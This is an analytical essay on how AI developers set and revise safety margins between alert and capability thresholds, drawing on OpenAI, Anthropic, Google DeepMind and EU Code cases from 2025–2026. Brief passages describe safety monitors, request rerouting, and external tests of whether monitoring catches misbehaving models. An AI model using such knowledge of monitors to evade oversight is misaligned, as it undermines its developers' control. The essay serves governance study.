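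Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible, even though the company could not be sure the model was dangerous (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave its next main model, GPT-5, the same precautionary rating.

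### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI used several cybersecurity tests as a warning and acted when a model passed them all. In November 2025, it judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best programming model at the time, to be below the High threshold but expected a model to cross it soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) announced OpenAI's first High rating for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

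OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat it or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test and set a "canary threshold" for each test. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

Passing all three tests did not prove that the model was at High, because the tests were easier than real attacks. For example, the practice networks had no active defenders, and one test covered only flaws in web applications. OpenAI therefore treated good results on all three as necessary for High but not sufficient. In effect, the canary thresholds served as an alert threshold, and OpenAI applied the High safeguards as soon as the model reached them.

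The difference from the previous model could be small. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges three times each, for 102 attempts, so the gain amounts to about three more successes, which chance could easily explain. The two models also did equally well on the test of finding exploits. CVE-Bench was only one part of the assessment, but a pass mark set between such similar scores would not reliably separate the models.

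Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex independently and found that it performed strongly on limited, well-defined tasks but was weak at long-term planning and avoiding detection. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the scenarios in the company's CyScenarioBench test. Irregular called the High rating a conservative choice, which is consistent with OpenAI's explanation.

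OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out the model being above the threshold, but someone who read only Altman's statement would think the company had measured it there.

The safeguards included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and giving vetted users more access to its advanced abilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors also sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cyber work. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect only a very small share of traffic.

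### Gemini, Astra and Mythos 5

Google DeepMind treats an alert as a reason to prepare. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. It thought a revised version might reach that level within months, so it planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Anthropic's default would have required stronger safeguards immediately unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently below the threshold. Google DeepMind's response keeps ordinary safeguards in place for longer, which is reasonable only if it can finish the stronger ones before a model reaches the critical level.

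OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra when it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and the precaution proved correct within a month, when the company confirmed them. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the strengthened controls. After the Critical rating, OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios. If OpenAI had waited for confirmation before tightening its controls, it would have spent more than three weeks developing a Critical model under weaker ones.

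In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it still concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The two conclusions are compatible, because a model can speed up work on known weapons without being able to help design new ones. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, set the higher threshold at substantial help for a moderately resourced state weapons programme. That help could include speeding up work by existing methods, even if no novel weapon was involved. Significant help for well-resourced attackers sounds close to that threshold. Under the older default, Anthropic would have had to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently below the threshold, which is more demanding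 than judging that the model had not crossed it.

### When the tests run out

An inability argument depends on tests that the model fails, and developers are running out of them. Anthropic had set the limit for SecureBio's virology questions at the experts' average score of 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already exceeded that limit, but Anthropic still judged the model to be far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. The expert average was therefore a poor marker of danger, and the test could no longer show how far a model was from it.

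Anthropic called the test saturated because models had passed the human baseline. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* does not count it as saturated, but reports that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind. A test can stop being useful in either case. It cannot measure further improvement when scores are nearly perfect. Evaluators may still see improvement after models pass the human baseline, but they have no agreed point from which to measure the margin.

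Human baselines can also be inconsistent. For a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI reported an average human score of 40% in its report on ChatGPT agent and a median expert score of 22.1% in its report on GPT-5.3-Codex. The difference may come from how the questions were scored or who took the test. But a company that sets its danger threshold at human performance could gain or lose almost 18 percentage points of margin by changing the baseline.

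Trials with human participants are harder to saturate, but Anthropic's planning trial had little room left for higher results. Under the same grading rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied people's scores by 1.53 and Opus 4 multiplied them by 2.53, which is about 1.65 times as much. Another increase of that size would bring the multiplier to 4.2, above the maximum of 4 that the trial could record when the comparison group scores 25%.

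When a model passes the available tests, assessors have to judge how much the remaining obstacles would hinder an attacker. For biological weapons, one obstacle is practical laboratory skill. Most experts Anthropic consulted considered it important, but some thought others exaggerated its importance. Anthropic did not know how improvement in a written trial translates into real ability and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

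An expert judgement that a model is below the threshold may be right, but it is difficult to subtract an elicitation gain from it. If the experts think laboratory work is still too difficult for a novice, the company cannot tell from a 10-point gain on a written test how much of the margin is left. It would have to ask the experts again, and they might disagree.

### Acting too early and acting too late

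Stronger safeguards give some legitimate users worse answers, even if the model turns out not to be dangerous. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent not to give detailed, practical help with biology that could also be used to make a weapon, and this can include work on vaccines. It planned to give more access only to vetted researchers.

OpenAI tested its slower monitor on a deliberately difficult set of examples. The monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, but about 35% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. Results on ordinary traffic should be better, because the difficult set included attacks that an earlier version had missed. Anthropic expected its classifiers to affect a narrow range of requests and moderately increase its computing costs.

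A simple calculation shows when these costs are worth paying. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. Acting is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

Suppose the safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent an expected $2 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. They are then worth adopting if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1%. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. With costs like these, acting when the company cannot rule out danger is a sensible rule.

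The calculation is harder at higher thresholds, where the required response may include halting development. If acting costs $1 billion and H is still $2 billion, the probability has to exceed 50% for acting to be worthwhile. But the harm at those thresholds should be greater too. If H is $100 billion, the break-even probability is again 1%. A high cost therefore does not by itself justify demanding stronger evidence of danger, although it gives a company more reason to want its model to be found safe.

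Acting late is also harder to correct than acting early. Anthropic can remove unnecessary classifiers from Opus 4, but it cannot take back instructions that an attacker has already used. Timing matters even more for protecting the weights, since better security cannot recover a stolen copy. Starting early gives a company practice too. Anthropic wanted to test and refine its ASL-3 measures before it needed them, partly because it expected the first version to have faults.

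However, a precautionary rating can become permanent without anyone finding out whether it was necessary. Once a company has paid for the safeguards, it has less reason to run an expensive trial that might confirm or rule out the danger. By February 2026, OpenAI was routinely treating its recent models as High in biology. Outsiders could not tell from the rating alone whether a model might have just reached the threshold or was far beyond it. A company can avoid this uncertainty by continuing to measure the model's ability after the safeguards are in place. It needs those measurements anyway to show that the model is still below the next threshold.

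## How margins are revised

Continued testing may also show that the margin was the wrong size, and a company can then change any of four things. In the earlier example, the capability threshold was a score of 70% and the alert threshold was 50%. Suppose someone publishes a scaffold that adds 12 points to the scores of existing models. The company can adopt the scaffold in its own tests, so a model that used to score 45% now scores 57% and triggers the alert. It can keep the old test and lower the alert threshold to 38%. It can test more often, in case better scaffolds follow. Or it can consult its experts again and move the capability threshold.

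Changes to the capability threshold need the most scrutiny. If experts move the danger point from 70% to 80%, the margin grows by 10 points even though the model is as capable as before. The new figure may well be right, because the 70% was also a judgement. But raising the threshold is the easiest way for a company to keep releasing a model that has come close to it.

### The 2023 response rules

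In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said that when a model triggered an alert, the company would activate the security measures for the next safety level and continue training if those measures were ready. If they were not, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious or the model was close to the next level.

If the test had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than the intended sixfold, Anthropic would design new tests, but it first had to confirm that the model was not close to danger. It also had to update the policy before training resumed, which required approval from its board after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. Suppose the alert came at 10 units of effective compute and the analysis put the danger point at 120. The buffer was then twelvefold, and Anthropic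 could raise the alert to 20 units.

If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then investigate what had gone wrong and change the policy, for example by testing more often or more thoroughly.

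Anthropic had a separate rule for a released model that turned out to be capable enough to trigger the alert because testers had failed to draw out its full ability. Anthropic would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that it usually wouldn't need to withdraw the model, because of the buffer. For example, if a model was just below the alert threshold, a new scaffold worth three times the training compute would bring it to only half the effective compute of the capability threshold. A scaffold worth eight times the compute would take it past the capability threshold. In an emergency, Anthropic planned to add the minimum safeguards that would let it responsibly keep serving existing customers.

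These rules were unusually specific about what to change after each finding. However, they gave Anthropic a reason to prefer finding that the test was too cautious, because this could end an expensive pause in training much sooner than building the next level's security would. Anthropic also needed to know the size of its buffer to apply the rule about overly cautious tests, and a year later it acknowledged that it could not estimate this with confidence.

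### From three months to six

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the three-monthly test for better elicitation with one after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic published a review of its first year at the same time, listing several ways in which it had fallen short of the original policy:

- It had finished its latest tests three days late.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts.
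- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, so it relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing techniques might have mattered, since Davidson and colleagues' estimate of the gain from step-by-step reasoning alone exceeded the sixfold buffer. Leaving out that technique would have mattered much less if Anthropic's models already reasoned step by step without being told to.

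According to the policy's change log, Anthropic lengthened the interval because testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. If new methods multiply a model's ability by 1.2 every three months, doubling the interval raises the elicitation factor in the margin formula from 1.2 to 1.44. The required margin then stays the same only if more thorough testing reduces the measurement error by the same factor of 1.2. For example, a test that could underestimate ability by a factor of 2 would have to improve until it could underestimate it by a factor of only about 1.67. This seems achievable, since METR reduced its error factor from 4.4 to 2.3 by adding tasks, but Anthropic published no such comparison.

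Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer and the allowance for post-training work costing up to 1% of the training budget. Anthropic explained that specific methods become outdated and that the science of testing was too immature to predict the precise buffer a model needs. The sixfold buffer suggested more precision than anyone could justify, but without a number it is harder to show that the margin was too small.

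The 2024 revision also changed who could alter the tests. Anthropic now required a case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, instead of a pass on tests fixed in the policy, so its staff could replace a test without the board's approval. This made it easier to adopt better elicitation quickly, but it removed an outside check on replacing a hard test with an easier one.

Anthropic loosened some capability thresholds and tightened others. It had originally treated early signs of autonomous replication as enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. It later decided that abilities at that level did not justify those safeguards, so reaching it would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025, it committed to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

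### The 2026 rewrite

By early 2026, it was becoming difficult to show that models were below the threshold for AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The table shows how the rules on elicitation and buffers changed.

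| Date | Version | When to retest for better elicitation | Numerical buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Every three months | Sixfold |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | After six months of accumulated improvements | None |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | After six months of accumulated improvements | None |
| July 2026 | 3.4 | No specific rule, but a Risk Report every three to six months | None |

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some internal ones. It describes their dangers, the evidence about their abilities, and the safeguards in place. Anthropic must also explain in the report whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, a much broader question than whether a model is below a threshold. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards, and grades its own progress toward them.

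Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no numerical buffer between an alert and a capability threshold and does not require a retest when elicitation improves. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but not when an old model gets a better scaffold. Each Risk Report must include test results for the released models it covers. Anthropic could rerun those tests with the latest methods but does not commit to doing so. Version 3.4 still seemed to be current in mid-November, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) linked to it as Anthropic's policy.

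Reports at fixed intervals provide less protection when progress speeds up. In the policy, Anthropic gives the example of effective compute growing ninefold in a year, or 81-fold if the rate of progress doubles. Over six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate. The ninefold growth would exceed the old sixfold buffer even without new elicitation methods. Under the earlier rule of testing at every fourfold increase, the interval would have shortened automatically from about 7.6 months to 3.8. The separate analyses of new models restore some of the lost protection, but they depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is significantly more capable.

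### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite is that if one careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unless others do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

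This reverses Anthropic's position from 2023. The company then allowed for lowering a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous, as it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The only reason it gave for substantially loosening its restrictions was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and it said it would consult governments first.

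Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. If it is about to develop a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

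In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that it broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination harder. In a follow-up post, thezvi adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so it depends mainly on trust. The 2023 version at least let readers compare Anthropic's conduct with a sixfold buffer and a three-month deadline, although Anthropic could reply that this version was also open to revision.

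A revision of this kind can also affect other companies through regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that voluntary frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If companies conclude that they cannot determine how large a margin should be, legislators who draw on their frameworks have less reason to require one.

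### When progress outruns the buffer

If the pace of progress suggests that its safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google DeepMind may run its early warning evaluations more often or move the alert threshold.

The 12-point buffer from the earlier example, which covers a gain of 3 points a month over four months, puts the alert threshold at 58% when the capability threshold is 70%. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, Google DeepMind can either lower the alert threshold to 50% or test about every ten weeks. Lowering the threshold immediately puts an existing model that scored 54% at its last test above it. More frequent testing avoids this but does not help against a new scaffold that adds 15 points at once.

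This is a sensible rule, since it lets the company respond before a failure occurs. But it doesn't specify how much faster progress has to be, and it leaves that decision to Google DeepMind. The company also has to notice the change in time, which Anthropic's experience suggests may be hard. Zinner reports that Anthropic disclosed in a November 2026 filing for its share offering that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards.

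### Updates under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice has the most direct rule for better elicitation. Under Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, a company must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. The grounds can include:

- a condition that the company had listed in advance as one that would defeat its case
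- a material change in the model's abilities, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one
- a material improvement in testing methods, or other signs that the original assessment was inaccurate.

A new scaffold could qualify either as a new tool for the model or as a better testing method. If the capability threshold is 70% and a model's score rises from 45% on an old test to 65% with the new scaffold, the company would have difficulty arguing that nothing material had changed. A gain of 2 points probably wouldn't be material. The Code leaves the cases in between to judgement.

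The company must finish the update within a reasonable time, or before release if the reason is a change it is making to the model itself. For its most capable models on the market, it must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. Exceptions include when the model has not changed and when the company will release a more capable one within a month. The first exception is a weakness here because elicitation can improve while a model stays the same. However, the company would still have to update the report if it knew of a material improvement.

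The Code also requires companies to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and keep a log explaining any changes. A company still makes the first judgement about its own margin, but it must give its reasons to a regulator that does not bear the cost.

### Retesting a released model

Under Anthropic's 2023 rule for under-elicited models, a company might have to reclassify a model after release. A copy of Anthropic's public update log running to May 2026 contains no case in which the company retested a released model with better elicitation and changed its classification. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because the log mainly covers changes to the policy. Still, the log gives outsiders no example of how the rule works in practice.

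The closest case is Astra, which OpenAI moved up to the Critical level after additional evaluations. That happened before release, so it doesn't show what a company would do if thousands of customers already depended on the model.

Retesting an old model is the most direct way to find out whether its original margin was wide enough, but a company has several reasons not to do it. A retest takes staff away from testing the new model, and a bad result could force the company to restrict a product it is selling. The company may also have replaced the old model before the retest is finished.

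### OpenAI's unfinished revision

By the end of November 2026, OpenAI had apparently not published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that it announced in August. It published an account of its safeguards on 18 November, covering training, internal use and release, but did not present it as a new framework.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would regularly revise how far AI may exceed human intelligence as safety measures, cyber defences and human abilities improve. Before crossing each new capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor its systems.

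OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. This resembles Anthropic's 2023 proposal to track effective compute through prediction error. A new scaffold can greatly increase what a model can do without changing either measure. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which would have to detect any gains from elicitation.

### Redefining a threshold as models approach it

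In version 3.0, one way to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was for AI to compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, so in version 3.1, released in April 2026, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities. That is probably harder to reach than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily make AI improve twice as fast.

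In July, Anthropic revised the definition again. Under version 3.4, AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, and the tools restore that speed, AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the rate is no higher than before. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and that it had proved difficult to define.

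Outside reviewers judged Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, one week after the July revision took effect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

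An estimate of 1.97 leaves almost no safety margin below a threshold of 2. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's separate estimate of how much faster capabilities are now advancing was also about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. With that much uncertainty, Anthropic could hardly have shown, as version 2.2 would have required, that it was sufficiently below the threshold.

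On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, the company based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met the threshold. Deciding from a forecast is a good way to preserve a margin, because measurements of past progress arrive too late. But Anthropic did not disclose which models it expected or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders could not check the forecast.

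This distinction between the company's overall progress and a single model may also affect whether external review is required. Version 3.4 makes it mandatory when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. It is unclear whether a finding about expected progress counts as such a conclusion. Anthropic had told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

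### When the developer revises its own margin

Developers pay most of the cost of a wide safety margin, but the public bears much of the risk if the margin is narrow. For example, Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, introduced around the time of the Astra decision, adds about 20% to its computing needs. A company with these incentives may sincerely find the arguments for a higher threshold more persuasive than those for a lower one, especially when a new model is nearly ready.

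The timing of a revision can make the conflict worse. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and judged in June that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed it. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to match the threat more closely, and the timing does not prove that the model influenced the wording. But readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same judgment under the previous version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list this change and the one to the AI research threshold in a separate section.

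There are good reasons to let developers revise margins, since they usually know the most about their models and can react fastest. They also do not always choose the easier option. Anthropic added thresholds in 2024 and 2025, and it based its November finding on a forecast when it could have waited for more data. Later that month, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

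*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed the 2026 rewrite among several reasons to doubt Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including delaying its Mythos model. These sacrifices are evidence of good intentions, but outsiders can't judge from them whether a particular threshold is in the right place.

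Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and propose changes to the policy. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, both the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can raise concerns. About once a year, it hires an outside organisation to check whether it has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

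External reviewers can judge the decisions, as METR did when it disagreed with Anthropic, but their access depends on the company. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, although METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons may be valid, but outsiders cannot verify them.

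OpenAI has given four outside organisations access to its internal systems, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules for disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their work as testing whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring would catch models that don't. None of the four has the stated task of checking how far a model is below a capability threshold or whether OpenAI has chosen the right margin.

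A company could reduce the conflict of interest without giving up control of its framework. It could fix the rules for each model before seeing the test results, and apply any later revision only to the next model. If it had to change a threshold sooner, it could publish the model's result under both the old and new thresholds. A model below both raises little suspicion. If the model is below only the new one, the company should have to convince someone who does not profit from the release that the change is justified.
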